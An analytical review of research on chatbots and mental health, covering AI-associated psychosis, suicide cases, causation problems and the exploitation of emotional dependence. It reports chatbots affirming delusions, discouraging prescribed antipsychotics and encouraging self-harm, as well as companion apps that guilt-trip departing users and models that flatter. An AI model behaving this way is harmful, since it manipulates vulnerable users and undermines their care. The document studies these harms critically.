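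Using Claude to judge Claude could bias the results. The researchers retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 as both simulated user and judge, and its score rose from 1.02 to 1.9. They point out that this is still better than GPT-5's 3.02, but that figure came from the original test, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. They also asked 27 clinicians to rate individual exchanges. The correlation between a clinician's rating and the software's was 0.49, slightly higher than the 0.41 between two clinicians. The software was therefore about as reliable as a single clinician, but clinicians often disagreed about which replies were concerning.

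### The limits of a simulated patient

Tests with simulated patients can show that a chatbot writes replies that might strengthen a delusion, but not that a person reading them would become more deluded. The simulated patient has no mind to destabilise, and if its messages become more paranoid, a language model is continuing the role it was given. A real user might find the replies ridiculous, close the app or ring a relative, or might stay up all night thinking about them.

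The tests also do not measure how often harm occurs. The simulated users in the audit were trying to make the chatbot fail, and the University of Oxford warns against treating the results as rates of harm in ordinary use.

Testing a chatbot on simulated patients can also make it look safer than it is. A column in BMJ Future Health (2026) notes that chatbots diagnose physical illness much better when another AI plays the patient, because real patients leave out symptoms and add distracting details. Real people in a mental health crisis may be just as unclear. Someone who is becoming manic might mention only a business plan, whereas a simulated user told to show mania will probably reveal more signs of it.

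Length also matters, though less within a single conversation than one might expect. The audit's conversations had a median of eight exchanges, and those in Moore and colleagues' logs had a median of 14 messages, or about seven exchanges. But some of Moore and colleagues' participants had hundreds of conversations and carried beliefs from one to the next. One participant repeatedly pasted in a message meant to bring back the chatbot's previous personality. A test that starts each conversation afresh cannot capture this. Patient records and case reports have their own weaknesses, but they do at least concern people who became ill.

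### Hopelessness and compulsive reassurance

A similar loop could deepen a suicidal crisis, perhaps without the AI saying anything false. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the audit, describes how this might happen in depression. A woman writes that she is a burden and that nothing will improve. The AI treats her withdrawal from other people as understandable. She feels understood at last and cancels a visit from a friend. Her hopelessness has now led to another lonely evening, which she can report the next day as evidence that nothing will improve.

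A good reply has to acknowledge her pain without accepting her conclusion. Moore and colleagues cite research suggesting that talking about suicidal thoughts can help, so silence would not be safer. In their logs, they confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots acknowledged the person's feelings in 66.2% of these cases, but discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in only 56.4%. They encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. These percentages are rough because they come from few messages and few people.

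Compulsive reassurance-seeking works differently because the chatbot usually disagrees with the fear. A man with OCD asks whether he could have caught a disease from a door handle, and the chatbot correctly replies that this is very unlikely. He feels better for an hour, and the relief teaches him to ask again the next time he is anxious. In a standard treatment for OCD, patients face the feared situation and resist the urge to check or ask, so that they learn the anxiety will pass anyway. A spouse who hears the question for the twentieth time may refuse to answer, but a chatbot can answer at any hour, as often as he asks.

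OCD had the lowest risk scores in the *Nature Medicine* audit. This may be partly because each reassuring answer looks harmless, and the damage comes from repeating it for weeks. More accurate or less flattering replies would not solve the problem, since the man already receives accurate answers that contradict his fear. He might do better with a reply that pointed out the pattern and declined to reassure him again, but to give it, the chatbot would need a record of how often he had asked.

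## Do chatbots cause breakdowns or attract people already at risk?

Psychosis is a state in which someone loses touch with reality, through delusions, hallucinations or badly disorganised thinking. "AI-associated psychosis" is a working name for psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen alongside chatbot use. It is not a diagnosis, and "AI-associated" describes only the timing. The central question is what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot. Simulations and chat logs cannot answer it, though they make it plausible that a chatbot's replies can strengthen a delusion.

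### Four explanations

Suppose a 22-year-old woman talks to ChatGPT every night in February, and by mid-March she believes that a dead friend is speaking to her through it. ChatGPT may have caused her illness, and she would have stayed well without it. It may have worsened or hastened an illness she would have developed anyway. It may have supplied only the content of her delusion, and without it she would have heard her friend on the radio instead. Or she may have used ChatGPT so heavily because she was already becoming ill, since people in the early stages of psychosis often sleep badly and look for explanations of strange experiences.

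| Explanation | Number of people who fall ill | What comes first | Effect of stopping chatbot use early |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot causes the illness | Rises and stays higher | Heavy use | Some people never fall ill |
| It worsens or hastens the illness | Rises for a time as people fall ill sooner, then levels off | Vulnerability or mild symptoms | Episodes come later or are milder |
| It supplies the content | Does not change | Either | Delusions are as severe but about something else |
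| Becoming ill increases use | Does not change | Early symptoms | None |

Both explanations can be true. The woman's first symptoms might lead her to use ChatGPT, whose replies then make the symptoms worse. Showing that she was already at risk would therefore not rule out that the chatbot harmed her. If it brought her illness forward by three years, she lost three healthy years in which she might have finished a degree.

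### One man's transcript

Most published case reports rely on what patients and relatives remember. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) also draws on the patient's chat transcript. The patient, a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history, took psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. He slept about five hours in total over the next six nights. He talked at length to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) to make sense of his psychedelic experience, and came to believe that his brain had been perfected and that scientists should study it. His partner and a friend went with him to the emergency department after about a week.

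ChatGPT gave him some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but it mostly encouraged him. One reply read, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." When he asked what mania was, ChatGPT said that people with mania usually lose insight, and treated his question as a sign that he still had it. It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic that the emergency doctors had prescribed. He refused it and told them that a chatbot's advice had influenced him.

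Doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act, and he then agreed to take olanzapine. His care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT". He improved over two weeks and went home. He later spent six weeks in a private hospital, where he again refused olanzapine but still recovered.

Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of his illness and call any contribution from ChatGPT speculative. Lack of sleep can also bring on mania, and he was under strain from work, gambling debts and a parent's death. His recovery does not show which factor caused his illness, because he stopped taking drugs, slept, took medication and lost access to ChatGPT at around the same time.

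The transcript is better evidence that ChatGPT interfered with his treatment. It contains the advice against olanzapine, and he cited such advice when he refused the drug. But people with mania often refuse medication, and he refused it again in the private hospital while his chatbot use was restricted. He later gave the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested that he see a doctor.

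### Other published cases

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no earlier psychosis or mania who came to believe, while using a chatbot, that she was communicating with a dead relative. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) reports that her delusions began after about two sleepless nights of intensive use, and that she was also taking stimulants. Her symptoms later returned while she was still using the chatbot. Doctors investigating a suspected side effect pay particular attention when it returns on a second exposure, but she had also stopped her antipsychotic medication before the relapse.

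Two other cases that Abesadze and colleagues summarise suggest how a chatbot could do harm without planting a delusion. A 19-year-old with a first episode of psychosis confided for hours a day in a chatbot he called Noah, whose replies supported his fear of medication. He stopped taking his tablets, and his illness appeared to resist treatment. He improved after his doctors switched him to a long-acting injection, though they also worked to restore his contact with other people. In the other case, a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history developed paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning after following a chatbot's misinformation about diet. Doctors have long known that bromide can cause psychosis, so the causal chain is unusually clear, but the chatbot contributed indirectly, through the poisoning.

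Case reports like these can establish that something happens and suggest how, but not how often, because doctors write up the cases that surprise them.

### Raine v. OpenAI

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a San Francisco court over their 16-year-old son Adam's death by suicide that April. The ongoing case concerns a suicidal crisis, not psychosis, but the dispute about causation is similar.

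The Raines allege that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided suicidal thoughts to it, and that its replies encouraged those thoughts and discouraged him from telling his parents. They also allege that OpenAI had weakened its safeguards before his death and that no one acted when its monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages. They filed his chat logs as evidence. OpenAI denies responsibility, and responded in November 2025 that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that he had sought information elsewhere, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times.

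Complete logs could show what Adam wrote, what ChatGPT replied and in what order. They could confirm or refute an allegation that a particular reply discouraged him from seeking help. Excerpts chosen by either side could be accurate but would be a poor guide to the whole, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line a hundred times and still give dangerous replies in between.

Logs cannot show whether Adam would have lived if he had never used ChatGPT. They leave out most of what he thought, heard from other people and read elsewhere. The allegations about OpenAI's internal decisions need other evidence, such as company documents and testimony.

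A jury can reach a verdict despite this uncertainty. To prove negligence in California, a plaintiff generally must show that the defendant's conduct was more likely than not a substantial factor in the harm, but not that it was the only one. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts would therefore not automatically defeat the claim. But a verdict for the Raines would concern one death and could not show how many other users were in danger. If the case settled, the jury would not decide what happened to Adam.

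### What hospital records add

Hospital records cover many more patients. In October 2026 news outlets reported that 61% of AI psychosis cases at one medical centre were first episodes. The figure comes from a paper in *JAMA Psychiatry* by Zachary Bergson and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They searched the records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026.

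The preprint *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* describes 73 patients who were found by searching for keywords such as "ChatGPT" and whose primary diagnosis included psychosis. Three raters read the patients' notes and judged that chatbot use had worsened or set off psychosis in 28 and had been neutral in 17. The other 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes contained no evidence that they had used a chatbot.

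Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 17 (61%) were in their first episode. *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) gives a figure of 29% for those who only had delusions about AI, and *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) gives 17.6%, or three patients, for the neutral users.

The share of people with a first episode who had AI psychosis could be far below 61%. If Vanderbilt had, hypothetically, treated 2,000 first episodes in that period, 17 would be less than 1% of them. The difference between the groups could also reflect how doctors take notes. A doctor who meets a newly psychotic patient asks about recent changes that might have triggered the psychosis, while a doctor who has treated someone for ten years may never ask about chatbots.

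The raters classed the chatbot as an amplifier of existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases, as a catalyst of new ones in only three, and as the object of the delusion in six. But they were judging from notes that doctors had written for other purposes, using a scale that nobody has clinically validated. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in early psychosis are vulnerable to chatbots because they are "hungry for answers". If so, the illness increases their chatbot use, and the chatbot then worsens the illness.

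Of the 28 cases, 24 came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. The months after that release made up a little over half of the study period, so about 16 cases would have come after it if they had been spread evenly. GPT-4o was known for sycophancy, so it is a plausible cause of the increase. But ChatGPT was also gaining users over those years, and once newspapers had reported on AI psychosis, doctors had more reason to ask about it and record the answer.

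Søren Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University, suggested in 2023 that chatbots might fuel delusions in people prone to psychosis. His group later searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients treated by the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. According to PsyPost, the researchers scanned more than ten million clinical notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings. They found 38 patients, with a median age of 28, whose chatbot use appeared to have had harmful consequences. Delusions were the most common problem, and others included suicidal thoughts, eating disorders, mania and compulsive reassurance-seeking. Abesadze and colleagues note that the records could not establish causation.

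That is about one patient in 1,400, compared with one in 7,700 at Vanderbilt. The difference does not show that Danish patients were at greater risk, because Østergaard's group counted several kinds of harm and the Vanderbilt team counted only psychosis. Neither group divided its cases by the number of patients who used chatbots, which would come closer to measuring the risk to those patients. Both also relied on someone mentioning a chatbot and staff recording it. Østergaard's group believes the true number is much higher, according to Neuroscience News. But if staff blamed a chatbot for a relapse that had another cause, that would inflate the count.

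Some psychiatrists have seen little sign of an increase. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, expected a surge of patients after reading the news but did not see one (Harvard Gazette, 2026). His experience is evidence against a very large effect, but a single clinic could not detect a small one. If a clinic normally sees 100 first episodes a year, chance alone commonly moves that number by ten in either direction, which would hide a 5% increase caused by chatbots.

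### OpenAI's weekly estimates

The largest numbers in this debate come from OpenAI's automated analysis of its own users. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, these percentages would amount to 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Diel and colleagues describe the 0.15% as including people with delusions, but OpenAI reports the two groups separately and says they overlap.

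Neither figure measures incidence, the number of people who newly become ill over a period. Someone who has had schizophrenia for 20 years counts the same as someone who fell ill this week. A person who shows signs for ten weeks appears in ten weekly estimates, so 560,000 a week could mean the same 560,000 people all year or as many as 29 million different people.

The figures are also based on signs in text, not diagnoses. OpenAI acknowledges that they include some false alarms and may change significantly as its methods improve.

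OpenAI's figures also can't show whether ChatGPT causes breakdowns, because OpenAI had no comparison group of similar people who did not use it. The World Health Organization estimates that roughly one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia. If ChatGPT's users resembled the world's population, about 2.7 million of them would have it, nearly five times OpenAI's estimate of 560,000 users showing signs of psychosis or mania. Many of those 2.7 million would be well in any given week, but 560,000 is still not obviously more than one would expect if the chatbot had no effect.

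### How many cases coincidence would produce

When a product has hundreds of millions of users, many of them will become ill for unrelated reasons. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Hannah Jongsma and colleagues estimated that about 27 people in every 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year. ChatGPT has had 800 million weekly users, according to *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*. If they fell ill at this average rate, the number of new cases a year would be:

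800,000,000 × 27 / 100,000 = 216,000

That is more than 4,000 a week even if chatbots have no effect. The true figure could be higher, because psychosis often begins in early adulthood and young adults use chatbots more than older people do. In each of these cases, a journalist or lawyer could truthfully report that the person had been using ChatGPT before becoming psychotic. Even if only 1% of users talked to it for hours a day, for reasons unrelated to illness, they would account for about 2,160 of these new cases a year.

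The same reasoning applies to suicide. At the worldwide rate of about nine deaths per 100,000 people, around 72,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide each year. A few dozen well-publicised cases of either kind therefore cannot show that chatbots raise the risk.

They cannot show that chatbots are harmless either. If ChatGPT caused a 5% rise in new psychotic disorders, the 10,800 extra cases a year would be very hard to pick out among the other 216,000. The calculation also leaves out people who were already ill and got worse.

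Coincidence easily explains why a patient in one of the published cases had used a chatbot that year. It explains less well an illness that begins during two sleepless nights of continuous conversation, as with the woman whom Pierre and colleagues treated. But mania makes people sleepless and talkative, so an illness that was already beginning could produce such nights. Neither possibility accounts for chatbots telling a manic man he is enlightened. Chatbots did send such replies, but it is uncertain how much difference they make.

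### Radios, televisions and chatbots

New technology has featured in delusions for at least two centuries. In 1810 the London apothecary John Haslam described James Tilly Matthews, a patient who believed that a gang was controlling minds with a machine called the Air Loom. Borut Škodlar and colleagues studied hospital records in Ljubljana from 1881 to 2000. They found that delusions of outside control with technical themes became more common after radio and television spread, but this does not mean that radio caused schizophrenia.

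Patients have believed that radio, television and websites were sending them personal messages, and Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, think AI psychosis is best understood as a modern form of a familiar illness. Caldwell and Ho (2025) likewise note in *Machine madness* that delusions often reflect the themes of a patient's society. The 28 Vanderbilt patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use fit this account well, since they could have got the idea from news and conversation about AI.

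Chatbots differ from television, however, because they respond to the user. A man who thinks a newsreader is speaking to him must find the hidden message himself, and the newsreader will never confirm it. If he asks a chatbot whether it has chosen him, it may reply yes and explain why. Carlbring and Andersson acknowledge that this interactivity may change the risk, because chatbots often agree with beliefs that a therapist would gently question.

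History therefore supports the view that technology supplies the content of delusions, but it is a poor guide to whether chatbots also strengthen them. A closer precedent would be a person who agrees with the delusion. Dohnány and colleagues use *folie à deux* as their comparison. In that condition, the person who took on the other's delusion sometimes improves after the two are separated.

### How little of the research tests causation

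Diel and colleagues reviewed 119 articles on the mental health harms of language model chatbots, and classified them by topic and type of evidence.

| Topic | Articles | Most common type | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms in general | 32 | Discussion only | 0 |
| Use for mental health support | 29 | Tests of replies to written prompts (18) | 1 |
| Overreliance in thinking and study | 15 | Correlations (5) | 3 |
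| Emotional dependence and problematic use | 36 | Correlations (19) | 1 |
| Psychosis | 7 | Discussion only (6) | 0 |

Only five of the 119 articles were experiments, and none of those was about psychosis. *The Psychogenic Machine* was the only psychosis article with new data, and its scripted conversations involved no patients. Diel and colleagues conclude that this research is still largely speculative.

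Their search ended in November 2025, so it missed the Danish and Vanderbilt studies, which added patients but did not test causation. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review from August 2026, still concludes that the evidence can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Later simulations cannot establish this either. For example, in *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) found that delusional language increased when chatbots talked to simulated users modelled on people who had posted about such experiences, but they make no clinical claims.

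Some counts in this literature also suggest more evidence than there is. Abesadze and colleagues refer to 35 "clinical cases", but these are 35 publications, including opinion articles and a survey of 1,004 students.

Evidence on whether distress or chatbot use comes first is better for anxiety and depression than for psychosis. Diel and colleagues cite a study in which 3,843 adolescents were surveyed twice. Those with more symptoms at the start were more likely to be dependent on chatbots later, but dependence at the start did not predict later symptoms. This suggests that distress leads to heavy use, at least among teenagers with common problems. Researchers have not shown the same for psychosis, though Diel and colleagues also cite evidence that people in a first episode often use search engines early on to look up their unusual experiences.

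### A trial that could separate the explanations

Researchers cannot ethically reinforce the suspicions of people at risk, but they could run a randomised trial of something that might protect them. Clinics already follow people at high risk of psychosis, who have mild or brief symptoms but not the full illness. Roughly one in five of them becomes psychotic within two years. Researchers could recruit those who use chatbots and randomly choose half to be offered either help to cut down or a version that does not affirm unusual beliefs. The other half would keep using chatbots as before, and everyone would receive the usual care.

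Participants would share their dated chat logs, and clinicians who did not know participants' groups would assess their symptoms every month. If chatbots cause or hasten psychosis in people at risk, fewer participants in the protected group should become ill. If chatbots only supply the content of delusions, the same number should become ill, but with fewer delusions about AI. If illness makes people use chatbots more, symptoms should worsen before use increases, and the protection should not affect who becomes ill.

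To tell whether chatbots cause illness or only hasten it, researchers would have to follow both groups for many years. If the gap in illness between the groups closed over time, that would mean chatbots had hastened illnesses that would have happened anyway, while a lasting gap would mean that some people had avoided illness altogether.

Such a trial is feasible because psychosis is common in this group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 15%, researchers would need about 900 people in each half. In the general population, detecting the same one-quarter reduction over a year would take about 800,000 people in each half. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a simpler study, planned by a team from the University of California, San Francisco and Stanford, that will compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records. That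 could show whether symptoms or heavy use came first, but without random assignment it could not rule out other causes.

The trial would leave out people with no known risk, and most people who develop psychosis have never attended a high-risk clinic. Including them would require the long-term population studies that Shah and Morrin call for. A country with national health registers, such as Denmark, could link consenting residents' chatbot use to their later diagnoses. Researchers could also compare the number of new cases before and after a company suddenly changes its model. OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update reduced undesirable replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. If such replies had been making many people ill, new cases should have fallen afterwards among heavy ChatGPT users but not among similar non-users. Checking this would require usage records that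 only OpenAI has.

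## When does emotional dependence become exploitation?

A company can treat its users unfairly even if its chatbot never makes anyone ill. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot every night may find it hard to stop, and the company can profit from that. Whether this is exploitation or ordinary business depends on what makes a profit unfair.

### A bottle of water in the desert

In *Exploitation* (1996), one of the most influential modern accounts, Alan Wertheimer argued that one person can take unfair advantage of another even when both gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of a hiker, lost in the desert, who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. The water saves his life, so he gains far more than the seller, but he is still worse off than he would have been with a fair price. Similarly, the company behind a companion chatbot could exploit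 a lonely widower even if the chatbot makes him happier.

The seller in this example tells no lies, so exploitation does not require deception. Nor does it require bad intentions, since some slaveholders may have sincerely believed in a natural hierarchy of races and still exploited the people they enslaved. The philosopher Benjamin Ferguson thinks an exploiter must at least believe that the gain wrongs the other person, or be negligent in failing to believe it. By this standard, a company could become an exploiter without planning to. If its software tested thousands of messages and kept the ones that made users stay longer, the company should have noticed that it was putting pressure on lonely people, even though nobody had decided to do so.

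Profiting from a need is often fair. A café that sells a hungry man a sandwich at the usual price gains from his hunger without wronging him. Wertheimer measures a fair price by what people would pay in a competitive market where neither side could take special advantage of the other's ignorance or desperation. Chatbot companies gain users' time, attention and personal information as well as money, but their terms can be judged in a similar way, by asking what a well-informed user would accept if he could easily leave.

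The philosopher Robert Goodin starts from dependence instead of price. He thinks we have a duty to protect people who are vulnerable to us, whatever made them vulnerable, and that exploiters take advantage of them instead. In *Reasons for Welfare* (1988), he argues that relationships are most open to exploitation when one side needs something important and cannot get it elsewhere, and the more powerful side can give or withhold it at will. Patients in therapy are often in this position, which helps explain why professional codes forbid therapists to have sex even with willing patients.

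These accounts suggest a test with three questions:

1. Does the user have a relevant vulnerability?
2. Does the operator gain from it?
3. Is the gain unfair, either because an informed user who could easily leave would refuse the terms, or because the operator is failing to protect someone who depends on it?

If a widower who depends on a chatbot pays the same $10 a month as everyone else, he is vulnerable and the company gains, but the price may well be fair. If the company doubles his price after he writes that he cannot sleep without saying good night to the chatbot, the price is also unfair.

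### Pressure when a user says goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies (374 of 1,000) put emotional pressure on the user to stay. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. No replies from the sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, did this. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the chatbot would suffer if left alone, or described it grabbing the user by the arm.

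The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. They asked 1,161 American adults to chat for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot the researchers had built, and then to say goodbye. After an ordinary farewell from the chatbot, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say, they sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. All five tactics in the experiment kept people longer. People wrote more because the hint made them curious or because the pressure angered them, not because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after one of these replies, and in about three-quarters the person repeated that they were leaving.

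The participants lost only a minute and a half in a single paid session, so the experiment does not show how such pleas affect a lonely person who hears them every night. But it gives good reason to think the pressure is unfair. It delayed users who had decided to leave without giving them anything they enjoyed, so an informed user would have little reason to agree to it.

The answer to the first question varies between users. In a further experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it relies more on ordinary curiosity than on attachment. It is a minor manipulation of someone with a busy evening ahead, but the same kind of tactic is much closer to exploitation when the user depends on the chatbot and believes it will suffer.

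The audit cannot show whether the companies designed these replies. A language model trained on fiction might produce clingy farewells without being designed to, and users write many of Character.AI's characters. But companies have had good reason to check since the findings appeared in August 2025, so ignorance is now a weak excuse under Ferguson's standard.

Competition may not solve the problem. De Freitas and colleagues showed another 1,137 people one of these farewells and asked how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 after a neutral reply, 74 after the chatbot grabbed the user's arm, and 43 after the hint, the most effective tactic. A company that feared losing customers would therefore have a reason to drop the arm-grabbing but not the hint.

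### When people prefer to be flattered

Sycophancy is a harder case because many users like it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality than more critical ones. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and said they were more willing to use it again, though the researchers did not check whether anyone did.

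In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 participants talk to a sycophantic model, a neutral one and a challenging one, all unlabelled, and then pick the one they would most like to continue with. Participants chose the sycophantic model 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging model more often praised its objectivity.

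The same team also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, most of whom discussed personal topics with an assigned model every other day. By the end, users of the sycophantic model were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral model. The difference is small, and users of the sycophantic model spent no less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues think that feeling easily understood by the model made human company seem less satisfying by comparison.

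A company can reasonably reply that it gives people what they choose, but a choice is weaker evidence of fair terms when people don't know what they are choosing. Preferences may also depend on the question. In an experiment from *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), participants saw unlabeled replies and preferred a model's original ones when asked only what they liked at that moment. When also asked to consider self-discovery, they chose a retrained model's replies more often than before, though still without a clear majority.

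Flattery does not always seem to be exploitation. A woman who asks for encouragement before a job interview and gets it has lost nothing. The argument that it is exploitation is stronger when a company knows that its model misleads users about their marriages and chooses not to fix it because those users keep coming back. Showing this would require internal documents as well as evidence of users' preferences.

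### Trials of loneliness and dependence

Many surveys find that heavy chatbot users are lonelier. 404 Media describes a twelve-month study of more than 2,000 people in which higher chatbot use was associated with greater loneliness. But lonely people may turn to chatbots more, so researchers have begun to randomly assign people to different kinds of use.

In a four-week trial, Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They measured loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use (*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, 2025). The assigned voice and topic had no significant effect on these outcomes.

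People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse in every group. This is a correlation, like those in the surveys, because the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, though news reports often gave it as the trial's main finding. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using ChatGPT at all makes people lonelier.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the chatbot's behaviour more precisely. They altered the internal activity of a Llama model to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions joked, feigned emotions and showed interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to have short conversations with one version every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or politics.

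At first, people found the warmer versions more engaging than the colder ones by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was only 4 points. Yet people assigned to the warmer versions reported more sadness when conversations ended and a stronger wish for AI companionship in future, each by about 6 points. Kirk and colleagues compare this with habits in which wanting something outlasts liking it. They estimate that for every 11 people who have personal conversations with a warm model, instead of political ones with a cold model, one more person will come to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

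This is some of the best evidence that design can produce attachment. It doesn't show addiction, because the changes were small and self-reported, and the sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Warmth had no detectable effect on loneliness or emotional health. Attachment peaked with a moderately warm version, and the researchers found that typical commercial models were getting closer to that level of warmth.

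In a much larger French trial, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the rest carried on as usual. Those asked to talk to an AI became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with life than the rest. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, the trial included 12,365 adults, and those assigned to chatbots enjoyed the conversations but ate more meals alone.

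Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, blocked access to AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users, some for two weeks and the rest for one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, which would move an average user from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. They also saw more people in person, but their mood and general wellbeing did not improve significantly. Most of them had used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help instead. A chatbot can therefore displace time with other people even when users are not emotionally dependent on it.

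Both trials provide causal evidence that ordinary AI use can make people somewhat lonelier, although participants knew which group they were in and rated their own feelings. Neither trial provides much evidence about severe dependence. Zhao and colleagues recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most attached users, and the French team assigned daily conversations to people who might never have sought them. The results matter most for the first question of the test. If a company's product makes a person lonelier and the company then sells them relief, it has helped create the need it profits from, unlike the seller in the desert.

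### What subscriptions and advertising reward

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, which give companies different incentives. Suppose each message costs a company half a cent in computing. One user pays $10 a month, and another sees ads that earn the company one cent per message.

| Messages a month | Profit from the subscriber | Profit from the user who sees advertisements |
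|---|---|---|
| 300 | $8.50 | $1.50 |
| 3,000 | −$5.00 | $15.00 |

These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a company that charges a flat fee would prefer a customer who keeps paying and seldom writes. It is mainly tempted to make leaving painful, for example by deleting a character's memories when a subscription lapses. A company that relies on advertising gains from every extra message, and from knowing when someone is likely to buy. A company that sells in-app purchases gains from making offers at emotional moments, such as selling a lonely user a voice message from his companion just after he argues with it.

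Companies mix these models, and a subscriber who uses an app constantly may also be less likely to cancel. The farewell audit does not show a simple pattern either. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertisements, but PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates of emotional pressure, while Chai had the lowest of the five apps that used it.

General-purpose chatbots have moved towards advertising too. In October 2025 Meta announced that from December it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise the posts and advertisements they see. It said it would not target advertisements using conversations about sensitive subjects such as health, religion, sexual orientation and political views. In January 2026 OpenAI announced a test of advertisements in ChatGPT for American adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. It promised to keep advertisements away from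 conversations about health, mental health and politics, and not to sell users' data to advertisers. The advertisements could still reflect what the user was discussing.

Both companies' announced rules therefore excluded health topics, but a vulnerable person may never mention health. A woman who writes that her husband has moved out, for example, hasn't obviously raised a health topic. An advertisement for a removal firm at its usual price would fairly offer her something she needs. An advertisement for an expensive loan would probably fail the test if she were shown it because she seems desperate. A rule that lists forbidden topics would treat both advertisements the same way, so companies would also need rules about what they may sell to people in distress.

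### Losing a companion

In early 2023 the company behind Replika removed erotic role-play from the app, and De Freitas and colleagues note that users described reactions resembling grief. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, in August 2025, many users similarly protested that they had lost a friend or confidant. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days, then withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

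These users were in much the same position as the people Goodin describes. They wanted one particular companion, could not get it elsewhere, and depended on a company that could change it overnight. A sale like the one planned in Character.AI's bankruptcy can also transfer the relationship to an owner the user never chose.

By restoring GPT-4o only for subscribers, OpenAI could gain from users' attachment to it. But OpenAI charged the standard subscription price, and an older model costs money to run, so this looks more like an ordinary sale than exploitation. A special fee for the people who had protested most would have looked more like exploitation.

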